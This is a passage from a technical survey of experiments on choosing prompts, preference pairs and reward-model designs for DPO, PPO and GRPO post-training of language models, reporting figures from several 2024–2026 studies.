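Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) recommend a seemingly opposite approach in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, which is to remove hard examples before running DPO. They split the preference pairs in half, train a model with DPO on each half, and measure its loss on the other half. They do this for three splits and average each pair's losses, which all come from models that weren't trained on that pair. A pair is hard if its average loss is high, which means that the models rank the two responses in the wrong order or barely distinguish them.

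Keeping the easier half of UltraFeedback raised Mistral-7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 15.1% to 27.1% and Llama-3-8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%. These rates are from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions that uses a model as judge, and are length-controlled to correct for the judge's bias toward long answers.

Gao and colleagues argue that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. In tests on a smaller dataset, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for one with 14 billion. To check whether the hard pairs were mislabelled, they flipped the labels on the hardest 40%. This didn't help, so those labels can't be mostly backwards. But this result doesn't rule out that the hard pairs are near-ties. In that case, about half their labels would be wrong by chance, and flipping them all would leave about as many wrong.

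Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, measured the difficulty of prompts instead of pairs. They sampled ten responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from the policy, scored them with a public reward model, and called a prompt hard if the average score was low. For training, they took the best and worst of five samples and ran DPO. The table compares the hardest quarter of the prompts with equally large random samples from the rest, by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2:

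| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Hard prompts still helped, but less, and the difference almost disappeared for the strongest model. Training on only the easiest 30% of prompts worked better than training on all of them. It raised the Tulu model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.4% to 38.9%, but raised its score on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, by only 1.3 points. The team had found that 30% was the best share for this model by testing several shares on AlpacaEval 2, so the Arena-Hard result is the fairer guide.

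The team also checked whether hard prompts merely lacked a good winning response. Drawing 20 samples instead of 5, or taking the winner from a 70-billion-parameter model, didn't help.

Average reward is an odd measure of difficulty, because Bradley–Terry scores for different prompts aren't on a common scale. A low average could partly reflect the subject. Xiao and colleagues report that GPT-4o's difficulty ratings agreed with theirs in more than 85% of a sample, which suggests that average reward does at least partly reflect difficulty.

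A fourth definition of a hard prompt comes from Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) at the video company Kuaishou. In *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, they call a prompt hard if the SFT model's response scores well below GPT-4's. They kept only hard prompts for training a reward model, which removed about 10% of their prompts. Their experiments test the effect of later human review, so they don't show whether the choice of prompts helped.

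### Why the results conflict

| Study | What counts as hard | Training method | What the team kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | A pair that models trained on other pairs rank badly | DPO | The easier 50–60% of pairs |
| Xiao and colleagues | A prompt with a low average reward | DPO on the model's own samples | The easiest 30% of prompts |
| Shen and colleagues | A prompt with a low score against a reference | PPO | The lowest-scoring 10% of new prompts |
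| Hu and colleagues | A prompt on which the model trails GPT-4 | Reward-model training | About 90% of prompts |

The same prompt can be easy under one of these definitions and hard under another. Suppose a policy answers the request for career advice well. Its average reward is then high, so Xiao and colleagues would keep the prompt. If its two best answers are equally good, a pair made from them is hard by Gao and colleagues' definition, and they would drop it. If the policy has also learned to end each answer with a flattering sentence that the reward model overrates, its answers will score higher than the reference, and Shen and colleagues would drop the prompt for scoring too high.

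So part of the conflict is only a difference in wording. All three selection methods may be removing examples with an unreliable training signal. The label on a hard pair may be arbitrary or depend on a distinction the model can't detect, and the reward is wrong for a prompt with a suspiciously high score.

The algorithm could also matter. DPO gives a pair more weight when the policy ranks it the wrong way round, so hard pairs affect the model most. PPO has no such weighting, and if all the responses to a prompt are about equally poor, the update is small because none does much better than expected. Gao and colleagues say they tested their principle only for DPO. But switching to reinforcement learning doesn't by itself make hard prompts useful. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO runs on only the hardest maths problems scored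 1 to 11 points lower, across three models.

The kind of reward better explains when high-scoring prompts do harm. Shen and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt that Pre-PPO had discarded and measured how much the wording differed. Responses tended to vary widely in creative writing and role play and to be similar in maths and logic. Putting the maths and logic prompts back improved the overall result slightly, so the harm seems to have come from high-scoring creative prompts, for which the reward model had no known answer to compare with. When the reward is based on a known answer, a high score usually means that the model can do the task, and training on the prompt at worst wastes compute.

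The ByteDance models were also larger, with roughly 3 to 20 times as many parameters as the 7-to-9-billion-parameter models in most of the DPO tests, and both DPO teams found that more capable models handled hard material better. Separating these explanations would require ranking one set of prompts by each definition and training the same model on each selection with both DPO and PPO, which none of these teams did.

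### Prompts of middling difficulty

When a mechanical check marks each response right or wrong, difficulty has a simpler meaning. It depends on $p$, the chance that the current policy answers correctly. The variance of the reward is then

$$p(1-p)$$

which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero at either end. GRPO learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt, so a group of eight that are all right or all wrong teaches it nothing. At $p = 0.5$, that happens in fewer than 1% of groups. At $p = 0.9$, it happens in 43%, and at $p = 0.99$, in 92%. This is a special case of the theoretical result that training is slow when the policy's responses all get similar rewards.

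Several teams in 2026 built selection methods on this idea. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) describes selecting the prompts whose predicted success rate is closest to 0.5. *DARE* (2026) proposes sampling mostly prompts with success rates near 0.5 while giving every prompt some chance of selection, so that the model keeps training on both easy and hard prompts.

A prompt's difficulty changes as the policy improves, so any estimate of it goes out of date. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) uses past results to shortlist prompts and then checks them again. In a case study on maths problems, most of the prompts that passed the first stage but failed the second were relatively easy, which shows that the older results had become unreliable.

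Testing every candidate on the current policy avoids stale estimates but costs a lot of sampling. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, train a small separate model to predict success rates, using the results from all prompts so far. Their method, GPS, then chooses a batch of prompts that are near 0.5 and also differ from one another. They compared it with uniform sampling and with dynamic sampling, which generates responses to extra prompts and discards those with all-right or all-wrong groups:

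| Method | 1.5B model: maths average | 1.5B model: training time | 7B model: maths average | 7B model: training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 54.9 | 16 hours | 65.5 | 40 hours |
| Dynamic sampling | 56.5 | 30 hours | 67.0 | 77 hours |
| GPS | 56.5 | 16 hours | 67.4 | 49 hours |

GPS reached a given score in about 50% to 70% of the steps that uniform sampling needed. But a full run took no less time, and the 7-billion-parameter model took nine hours longer because its responses grew longer. Selecting prompts by difficulty explained only part of the benefit, since performance on arithmetic puzzles fell substantially when Qu and colleagues removed the component that keeps batches varied.

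Training on medium-difficulty prompts can be only slightly better than training on the full dataset. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* found a gain of 0.5 to 1.0 points. One reason may be that GRPO divides advantages by their standard deviation, which reduces how much influence easier and harder prompts lose. At a success rate of $p = 0.1$, the average size of an advantage is 36% of its value at $p = 0.5$ without this division and 60% with it.

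*Beyond Variance* (2026) pairs a prompt that the model rarely solves with one that it rarely gets wrong, instead of choosing prompts with a success rate near 0.5. The method gives extra weight to the rare success on the first prompt and the rare failure on the second. A success rate near 0.5 is a reasonable default for algorithms that learn from reward variance, but a different weighting can make other prompts useful.

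Nearly all this work uses maths or logic problems, and open-ended prompts, such as requests for career advice, have no success rate. The nearest equivalent is Shen and colleagues' scale, where 0.5 means that a response is as good as the reference. Since 90% of their new prompts scored above 0.5, the bottom 10% were roughly those on which the model matched the reference or did worse. Extending the selection to the bottom 20% mostly added prompts on which the model supposedly did better than the reference. Normalising by subject makes this correspondence inexact. On this reading, the ByteDance method is closer to choosing prompts that the model hasn't yet mastered than to choosing the hardest ones.

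### The order of training

Curriculum learning, which means training on easy material first and hard material later, has done little for DPO. Gao and colleagues got about the same result from easy pairs in random order as from sorted ones, so the benefit came from leaving hard pairs out. Xiao and colleagues sorted all their prompts from easy to hard, and the model did no better than with random order.

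With verifiable rewards, developers may not need to set the order of prompts. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) describes a method that gives more samples to prompts with varied outcomes. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, those prompts were mostly problems of intermediate difficulty, and a curriculum emerged as the model improved.

Shen and colleagues trained first on code and maths, the prompts whose rewards they trusted most, and the small model's coding score passed the baseline's plateau within 1,000 steps. They suggest that the model learns fine distinctions from these tasks before it learns coarse ones from creative writing. A simpler explanation is that the policy eventually learns to exploit the reward for creative prompts, and introducing them later gives it less time to do so. In their runs, scores on tasks with mechanical checks kept rising throughout, while scores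 on tasks without a known answer peaked at about 2,100 steps.

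## Experiments on obtaining winning and losing responses

Each prompt needs two responses and a decision about which one wins. The usual methods differ in who writes the responses, who picks the winner, and how far apart the two responses tend to be in quality. Most experiments on the choice of method use DPO because it trains the policy directly on the pairs.

### Ways to make a pair

The simplest method is to sample two responses from the policy and have a person or a model pick the better one. Both responses are on-policy, but they may be nearly identical.

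UltraFeedback, the public dataset used in many of the experiments on prompts, uses a pool of models instead. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how four different models answer each of about 64,000 prompts and GPT-4 scores the answers. To make pairs for DPO, developers take the highest-scoring answer as the winner and one of the other three at random as the loser. Training on these pairs amounts to distillation from stronger models, since no person judged the answers.

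A developer who wants larger differences between winning and losing responses can draw *n* samples from the policy, score them with a reward model, and keep the best and the worst. Xiao and colleagues did this with five samples per prompt.

Developers can also label pairs without a judge by having a large model and a small one answer the same prompt and assuming that the large model's answer is better. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) paired answers from Qwen 2.5 3B with answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. GPT-4o preferred the 3B model's answer 80.5% of the time.

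Sometimes the task determines which response wins. In maths, a correct answer can win against an incorrect one. Lambert's *Preference Data* gives an example with a writing constraint, in which the developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish with every sentence starting with the letter g, then asks for a goldfish poem without that condition. In the training data, the prompt includes the condition, the first poem is the winning response and the second is the losing one.

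An expert can also correct a flawed response, making the edited version the winning response and the original the losing one. The label is then fairly reliable, and the two responses differ mainly in what the expert corrected. But they also share most of their wording, and DPO is most likely to lower the winning response's probability when the pair is very similar. Geng and colleagues suggest creating pairs by having humans lightly edit weak models' answers, but they didn't test this.

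For harmful requests, a stock refusal can serve as the winning response, but the losing response has to comply with the request. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, DPO made models refuse less often when most of the training pairs consisted of two refusals.

### The arithmetic of selection

If the quality of a model's responses to a prompt is normally distributed, two random responses differ by $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 1.13, standard deviations on average. The best of four responses is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean and the worst is 1.03 below it, so they differ by 2.06 on average.

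These figures assume a perfect judge. Now suppose that the judge's score is the true quality plus a random error with standard deviation $\tau$. The average true gap between the selected responses shrinks to

$$\text{true gap} = \frac{\text{gap with a perfect judge}}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}$$

The last column of the table uses $\tau = 1$, so the judge's errors vary as much as quality does. Such a judge picks the better of two random responses 75% of the time.

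| Rule | Winner's quality | Loser's quality | Gap, perfect judge | Gap, noisy judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.56 | −0.56 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| Best of 4 and a random other | +1.03 | −0.34 | 1.37 | 0.97 |
| Best and worst of 4 | +1.03 | −1.03 | 2.06 | 1.46 |
| Best and worst of 5 | +1.16 | −1.16 | 2.33 | 1.64 |
| Best and worst of 30 | +2.04 | −2.04 | 4.09 | 2.89 |

Noise shrinks every gap by the same proportion, so the best and worst of four keep their advantage over a random pair. The noisy judge also picks the worse response as the winner in only about 11% of best-and-worst pairs, compared with 25% of random pairs. But it overstates the difference between the best and worst of four, scoring them 2.91 apart on average, twice the true gap.

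Bias in the judge does more damage than random error because it doesn't average out over many pairs. Suppose a judge has no random error but favors long answers, and length affects its scores as much as quality does. The highest- and lowest-scored of four responses then differ by an average of 1.46 standard deviations in quality and by the same amount in length. Choosing these extremes as the winning and losing responses therefore trains the policy more strongly toward both quality and length.

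The calculation also shows that methods with different names can produce similar gaps between the winning and losing responses. UltraFeedback's rule gives a gap only about a fifth larger than a random pair's, although responses from its pool of models probably vary more in quality than repeated samples from one model.

### On-policy or off-policy responses

Lambert writes that developers generally assume preference data should be on-policy, but that the need for this "is not well documented". He uses "on-policy" loosely to mean responses from the current family of models. On-policy pairs should have an advantage because their losing responses are mistakes that the policy needs to unlearn, and because they cover the kinds of responses that the policy generates.

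Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, asked when the advantage appears. They built three tasks in which length alone determined the true reward:

- Shorter responses were always better, so the ideal response was one that the reference policy rarely wrote.
- Responses near the average length were best, and the reference policy wrote these all the time.
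- Shorter responses were better, and the team also cut 95% of the responses in the preference data to artificially short lengths, so that the data no longer resembled the policy's own writing.

For on-policy DPO, they sampled several responses from the current policy, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked one. In the first and third tasks, on-policy DPO learned faster and ended with a better policy than DPO on a fixed dataset. In the second, all the methods did about equally well. Fresh samples therefore helped when the policy was far from the goal. Each round produced responses a little closer to the goal, and the reward model could compare them.

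Reward models learn length unusually easily, so these tasks favour any method that relies on a reward model. Tajwar and colleagues also tested ordinary instructions, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and two methods other than DPO. More frequent resampling again gave a higher reward, although they used another reward model as the ground truth.

In a test closer to practice, *Tulu 3* compared pairs built entirely from other models' responses with pairs that also included responses from the SFT model about to be trained. Including the SFT model's responses improved the average benchmark score after DPO.

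A small share may be enough. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, started from Tulu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model and mixed on-policy losing responses into pairs from other sources. They did this once with good winners and once with poor ones:

| Winners | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K (maths) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
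| Good | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| Good | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Poor | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Poor | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Poor | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

On-policy responses raised the AlpacaEval win rate by nearly 5 points when the winning responses were good and by about 2 points when they were poor. Increasing the share of on-policy responses from 10% to 20% brought no further improvement. However, when the winning responses were good, the TruthfulQA score fell by about 2 points.

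Comparisons like these are easy to confound, because on-policy and off-policy pairs often have labels from different judges and their responses may differ in average quality. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) removes the difference in judges by labeling both kinds of pairs with PairRM, a small model that compares responses. The on-policy pairs are two samples from the policy for every UltraFeedback prompt, and the off-policy pairs are the original UltraFeedback pairs.

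Pan and colleagues also identified a case in which on-policy losers should contribute almost nothing. Suppose that the winners are fixed, good responses and the losers are fresh samples from the policy. When $\beta$ is small, DPO gives all pairs roughly equal weight, so it pushes down each losing response in proportion to how often the policy produces it. Averaged over samples, this push is zero:

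$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

The policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so training can't make all its responses less likely at once. The remaining effect is to make the winning responses more likely, which is SFT with a weak KL penalty.

Their experiment on UltraFeedback prompts supports this. The first two columns below compare SFT on the winners with DPO on the same winners paired with fresh on-policy losers. The third column, from another of their experiments, shows DPO with the worst of five existing responses as a fixed loser.

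| Benchmark | SFT on winners | DPO, fresh on-policy losers | DPO, fixed worst losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 36.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.6 | 62.0 | 64.8 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 74.1 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.1 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| GSM8K | 79.5 | 79.7 | 80.4 |

The first two columns are close, but the third is higher on four of the five benchmarks. The policy evidently learned something from fixed bad responses that it didn't learn from its own fresh samples. The usual argument for on-policy losing responses implies the opposite, although Pan and colleagues didn't design the runs as a three-way comparison.

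The result doesn't contradict Tajwar and colleagues, who sampled both responses from the policy and used a reward model to pick the winner and the loser. The losers are then worse than the policy's average response, so the pushes no longer cancel. On-policy data seem to work best when a judge chooses among the policy's own responses, and less well when the policy's response is always the loser and the winner comes from another source.

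On-policy responses aren't strictly necessary, though. Geng and colleagues trained the same Tulu SFT model on response pairs written entirely by two small Qwen models, and its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4.

### A better winner or a wider gap

That result became known because DPO lifted the policy well above the responses it was trained to prefer. The Qwen model that wrote those winning responses had an average score of 57.5, about the same as the policy before DPO. Pan and colleagues argue, by contrast, that the quality of the winning response largely determines how well DPO works.

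Their main experiment used 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, each with five responses that a reward model had ranked from best to worst. When the best response always won, changing the loser from the worst to the second best lowered the AlpacaEval win rate only from 36.5% to 33.6%. When the worst response always lost, changing the winner from the second worst to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Before DPO, the model's win rate was 12.7%. A similar experiment on 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, another public dataset, gave smaller differences in the same direction.

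Changing one response also changes the gap, so the team built further datasets to separate the two effects. Winner scores and gaps in this table are in the reward model's units:

| Dataset | Winner's average score | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good winners, large gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| Same winners, better losers | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| Poor winners, large gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
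| Good winners, small gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| Same winners, worse losers | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| Poor winners, small gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

In the top three rows, one extra point of winner quality at a fixed gap raised the win rate by about 4 points, while one extra point of gap with the same winners raised it by about 0.9. In the bottom three rows, the increases were about 2.3 and 0.3. Within this range, better winners clearly mattered more than a wider gap.

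Geng and colleagues found contrary evidence. They removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before further training, 56.1 after SFT on the remaining winning responses, and 64.5 after DPO on the same winning responses paired with their losing responses.

A toy experiment illustrates the mechanism. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO with three headings in the winning answers and two in the losing ones raised it to 81.1, as the model turned almost every word into a heading. DPO with the labels reversed lowered the average to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with three headings in both answers left it at 6.1, close to the initial 5.9.

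They then compared several sources of response pairs for the Tulu SFT model, using the same prompts as Tulu 3's own preference data. GPT-4o had chosen the winners in that dataset from the answers of much stronger models, at a cost of about $10,000.

| Training pairs | Average of the model that wrote the winners | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tulu SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
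| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tulu 3 preference data | Stronger models | 63.0 |

The difference between the last two rows is too small to matter. Qwen 3B is also stronger in some areas than its average suggests. It scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, while the Tulu model scored 31.2, so the policy may have learned some maths from it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model is a clearer case because it trailed the Tulu model by about 10 points on GSM8K, yet DPO with its answers as winners still raised the Tulu model's score from 76.0 to 79.8.

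Geng and colleagues prove that this can happen in a much simpler setting, where the student is a classifier described by a single direction in space. Its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the ideal one. Training the student to prefer a better teacher's labels over a worse teacher's moves it along the difference between the two teachers' directions. Because the better teacher is closer to the ideal, this difference points partly towards the ideal, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The teachers' errors also move the student in wrong directions, but in a space with many dimensions these rarely align with the student's own errors. The student improves as long as training stops before the errors from the teachers build up.

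A formula that Pan and colleagues derived helps to reconcile the two results. If the winners come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the losers independently from $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The formula doesn't require the Bradley–Terry assumption. It depends on the ratio of the winning and losing distributions and gives neither priority, although Pan and colleagues take it as support for their emphasis on winners. Suppose 60% of winning maths answers and 40% of losing ones show their working, and the reference policy does so 80% of the time. SFT on the winners would pull the policy down to 60%. The DPO formula multiplies the odds of showing the working by $2.25^{1/\beta}$, which is about 3,300 when $\beta = 0.1$, so the policy would nearly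 always show it. The winners can therefore be worse than the policy, as long as they are better than the losers in a respect where the policy can still improve. Actual training stops far short of this optimum, but the 81 headings show the same kind of overshoot.

Geng and colleagues found that widening the quality gap between winning and losing responses helped only up to a point, as did improving the winners. They built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. The trained models' scores rose with the average gap until it reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Better winners helped until they matched the quality of the policy's own responses and made little difference after that. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the AlpacaEval win rate kept rising up to the best winners. But their datasets may all have had gaps beyond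 the point where widening them helps, and many of their winners may have been worse than the policy's own responses. If so, the two sets of results would agree. Scoring the policy's own responses with Pan and colleagues' reward model would directly test whether many of the winners were worse.

The choice of benchmark also explains some of the disagreement. Changing the winners had its largest effect on AlpacaEval, where a model judges open-ended answers. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, going from the second-worst winner to the best raised the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points and the GSM8K score by 1.1. Similarly, when Geng and colleagues replaced the 1.5-billion-parameter pairs with the 3-billion-parameter ones, the AlpacaEval score more than doubled, from 15.8 to 36.1, while the average of all 11 benchmarks rose by 4.1 points. Developers therefore have more reason to seek good winners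 if they want polished answers than if they mainly want correct arithmetic.

The two accounts still lead to incompatible advice about some pairs. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) recommends discarding pairs with weak winners during training, and Hu and colleagues hold that a winner should come from a model at least as good as the policy. Either rule would have excluded the 1.5-billion-parameter pairs, which helped. Conversely, Geng and colleagues found that two datasets with excellent winners made the policy worse than before training. These datasets paired responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with responses from its 32- and 14-billion-parameter versions. DPO lowered the probability of both responses in these pairs, and the team suspects that this taught the policy to avoid good answers.

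Xiao and colleagues' failed attempt to improve hard prompts is also some evidence against the view that better winners are what matters. Winners from a 70-billion-parameter model didn't help, possibly because the winner and the loser then came from different models. The policy could lower the loss by learning which model wrote a response, without learning what made the winner better.

### Large or moderate gaps

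If the benefit of a wider gap levels off, taking the best and worst of many samples may be wasteful or even harmful. In the earlier work that Pan and colleagues list, Khaki and colleagues (2024) and Gou and Nguyen (2024) favour large gaps, while Pattnaik and colleagues (2024) and a separate 2025 paper by Xiao and colleagues favour moderate ones. Khaki and colleagues also found that pairing the best of several responses with a random other one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst. With four responses, by the arithmetic above, the random pairing keeps the same winner but has a gap a third smaller on average. The similar results are therefore consistent with both a plateau and the view that winners matter most.

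Melikidze and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2026. For each UltraFeedback prompt, 30 open models from 12 families wrote a response. A judge model rated responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions. The researchers then chose one pair per prompt by nine different rules and trained the Tulu SFT model on each resulting dataset with DPO. They also trained a separate reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2. These are the gains over the starting model, in percentage points, for six of the rules:

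| Rule | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 27.8 |
| Best of 4 and a random other | 3.7 | −0.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 28.7 |
| Best and worst of 30 | 2.2 | −1.6 | 15.0 | 28.9 | 31.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B over 0.6B | 5.5 | 4.7 | 13.0 | 31.6 | 10.0 |
| Two responses likely to be the best | 1.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 22.4 |
| One likely best, one likely worst | 5.5 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 | 31.2 |

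The last two rules use a reward model that also estimates the uncertainty in its scores. Both rules draw a plausible score for every response and pick the response with the highest. They then draw new scores, and one rule picks the highest again while the other picks the lowest. The judge rates only the two chosen responses, whereas finding the best and worst of 30 requires rating them all.

Pairs of two strong responses did badly, so a good winner isn't enough when the loser is nearly as good. This agrees with the results for Geng and colleagues' strongest pairs. Large gaps between winner and loser brought big gains on AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA. On maths and precise instructions, however, pairing the best and worst of 30 responses did no better than random pairing, and the IFEval score fell below the starting model's. The rule that usually finds a large gap, but not always the largest, did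 well on all four benchmarks.

This gives the critics of the best-and-worst rule some support. With 30 candidates, the lowest-rated response is likely to be one the policy would never write, and the highest-rated one is more likely to rank first because of the judge's errors. But the rules also differ in other ways, including which models supply the winners, so the table doesn't show that the size of the gap caused the difference. A cleaner test would keep the same winner and vary the loser gradually from the worst of 30 towards the middle.

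The ranking of the rules also depends on the training method. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the comparison with IPO and with SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference policy and adjusts for length. Random pairs and UltraFeedback's rule did much better than they had with DPO, as long as the dataset was large. The two Qwen models' pairs did much worse.

A reward model trained on those Qwen pairs also did poorly, far worse than even one trained on random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues blame a lack of variety, since the same two models wrote every pair. A reward model can fit such data by learning to recognise the larger model's style, which helps little in judging responses from other sources. Reward models also needed more data than DPO. DPO did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from the team's two proposed rules than with 60,000 random ones, but a reward model needed about 40,000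 of the team's pairs to match one trained on the complete original dataset. A language model replaced human labellers in all these experiments, so the savings in human labels are a projection.

For reward models, Hu and colleagues recommend having GPT-4 rate each response from 1 to 5, then dropping pairs with equal ratings as uninformative and pairs with very different ratings, such as 5 and 1, as too easy. This filter removed nearly 60% of their pairs before human review, but they didn't test its effect separately. Melikidze and colleagues, by contrast, got their best reward models using rules that select pairs with wide gaps. The two approaches conflict only if pairs dropped from human review are also dropped from training. A developer could keep the obvious pairs with the model's labels and pay people to judge the closer ones.

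## Experiments on training reward models

Reinforcement learning, best-of-n sampling and online DPO need a judge that can score new responses, unlike DPO on a fixed dataset. Developers now build that judge in four main ways.

### Four designs

| Design | What it takes in | What it puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar Bradley–Terry model | A prompt and one response | One number |
| Pairwise model | A prompt and two responses | Which response is better |
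| Generative reward model | A prompt and one or more responses | Written reasoning, then a score or a verdict |
| Rubric reward model | A prompt and one or more responses | A list of criteria, a verdict on each, and a total or an overall winner |

A scalar model is a language model whose last layer outputs a number instead of predicting the next token. It reads each response once, so it takes the least compute to run. A pairwise model compares two responses and can't score one alone. Ranking eight responses by comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if the developer runs each one in both orders to cancel position bias. A generative reward model uses more compute per judgement because it writes text, but a developer can often improve its accuracy by sampling several judgements and averaging them.

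The designs overlap. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) presents STEP-GRM, a model that writes a rubric and then compares two responses under each criterion, so it is pairwise, generative and rubric-based.

### From criteria to a score

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, built a rubric reward model called ReVeR from two 4-billion-parameter models, one that writes the rubric and one that judges. One of their test prompts asks which college the model would recommend and requires the letter p to appear at least 15 times. A response to it goes through these steps:

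1. The first model reads only the prompt and writes a list of criteria. Each is either a hard rule, which a response must meet, or a principle, which it can meet to some degree. The requirement of 15 p's becomes a hard rule.
2. The second model reads the prompt, the rubric and one response. If a program can check a criterion, it writes and runs a short Python program. For response A, the program counts 16 p's.
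3. It gives each hard rule a score of 0 or 1 and each principle a score from 0 to 100.
4. A formula combines the scores, where $h$ is the number of hard rules met and $\bar{p}$ is the average score on the principles:

$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

The second term is always below 1, so good marks on the principles can never make up for breaking a hard rule. Response A scored 3.10, which corresponds to three hard rules met and an average of about 10 out of 100 on the principles. Response B, with 13 p's, scored 2.00. (Neither response named a college, which may explain the low marks on the principles.)

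The expert label also favours A. Rubric-ARM, a pairwise rubric model with 8 billion parameters, wrote nearly the same rule but checked it by reading. It chose B on all three repeats, whichever response came first. One hand-picked example proves little, but it shows that a judge can have the right criterion and still choose the wrong response.

Many rubric rewards use a weighted average of the criterion scores instead of ReVeR's strict priority for hard rules:

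$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

However, equal weights don't give the criteria equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu et al., 2026) scores each criterion as the judge's log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". A criterion's reward gain is the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. Suppose three criteria have gains of 30, 10 and 10. A response that meets only the first gets 30 points, while one that meets only the other two gets 20, so the response that meets fewer criteria scores higher.

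Fan and colleagues found that rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain made the rankings worse, even though they used the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. With Mistral-7B as judge, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling divides each score by its gain, which magnifies the noise in the criteria that the judge distinguishes least well. After rescaling, a 5-point error is a sixth of a criterion if the gain is 30, but half of one if the gain is 10.

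Their own method instead limits extreme scores. For each group of responses, it splits all the criterion scores into a low and a high cluster and clips every score to the range between the two clusters' medians. If that range is 12 points wide, the two responses in the example earn at most 12 and 20 points, which restores the correct order.

Clipping improved the rankings modestly. On a harder set of responses, it raised the share of groups in the right order from 14.9% to 16.1% with Mistral-7B as judge and from 37.0% to 42.1% with Qwen3.6-27B. Switching to the better judge helped far more than clipping did. But clipping had a large effect on a trained policy. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts, using three random seeds per method. The average WritingBench score was 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training with raw scores and 52.2 after training with clipped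 ones, and the standard deviation across seeds was below 0.5. GRPO uses the size of the reward differences as well as their order, so one extreme score can dominate an update. This may be why clipping helped the policy more than the rankings. WritingBench was graded by a different model from the training judge, which makes the result more credible.

On another test set, the importance weights that came with the benchmark did not consistently improve ranking accuracy. They raised it in four of ten settings, lowered it in four and made no difference in two.

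### More data or cleaner data

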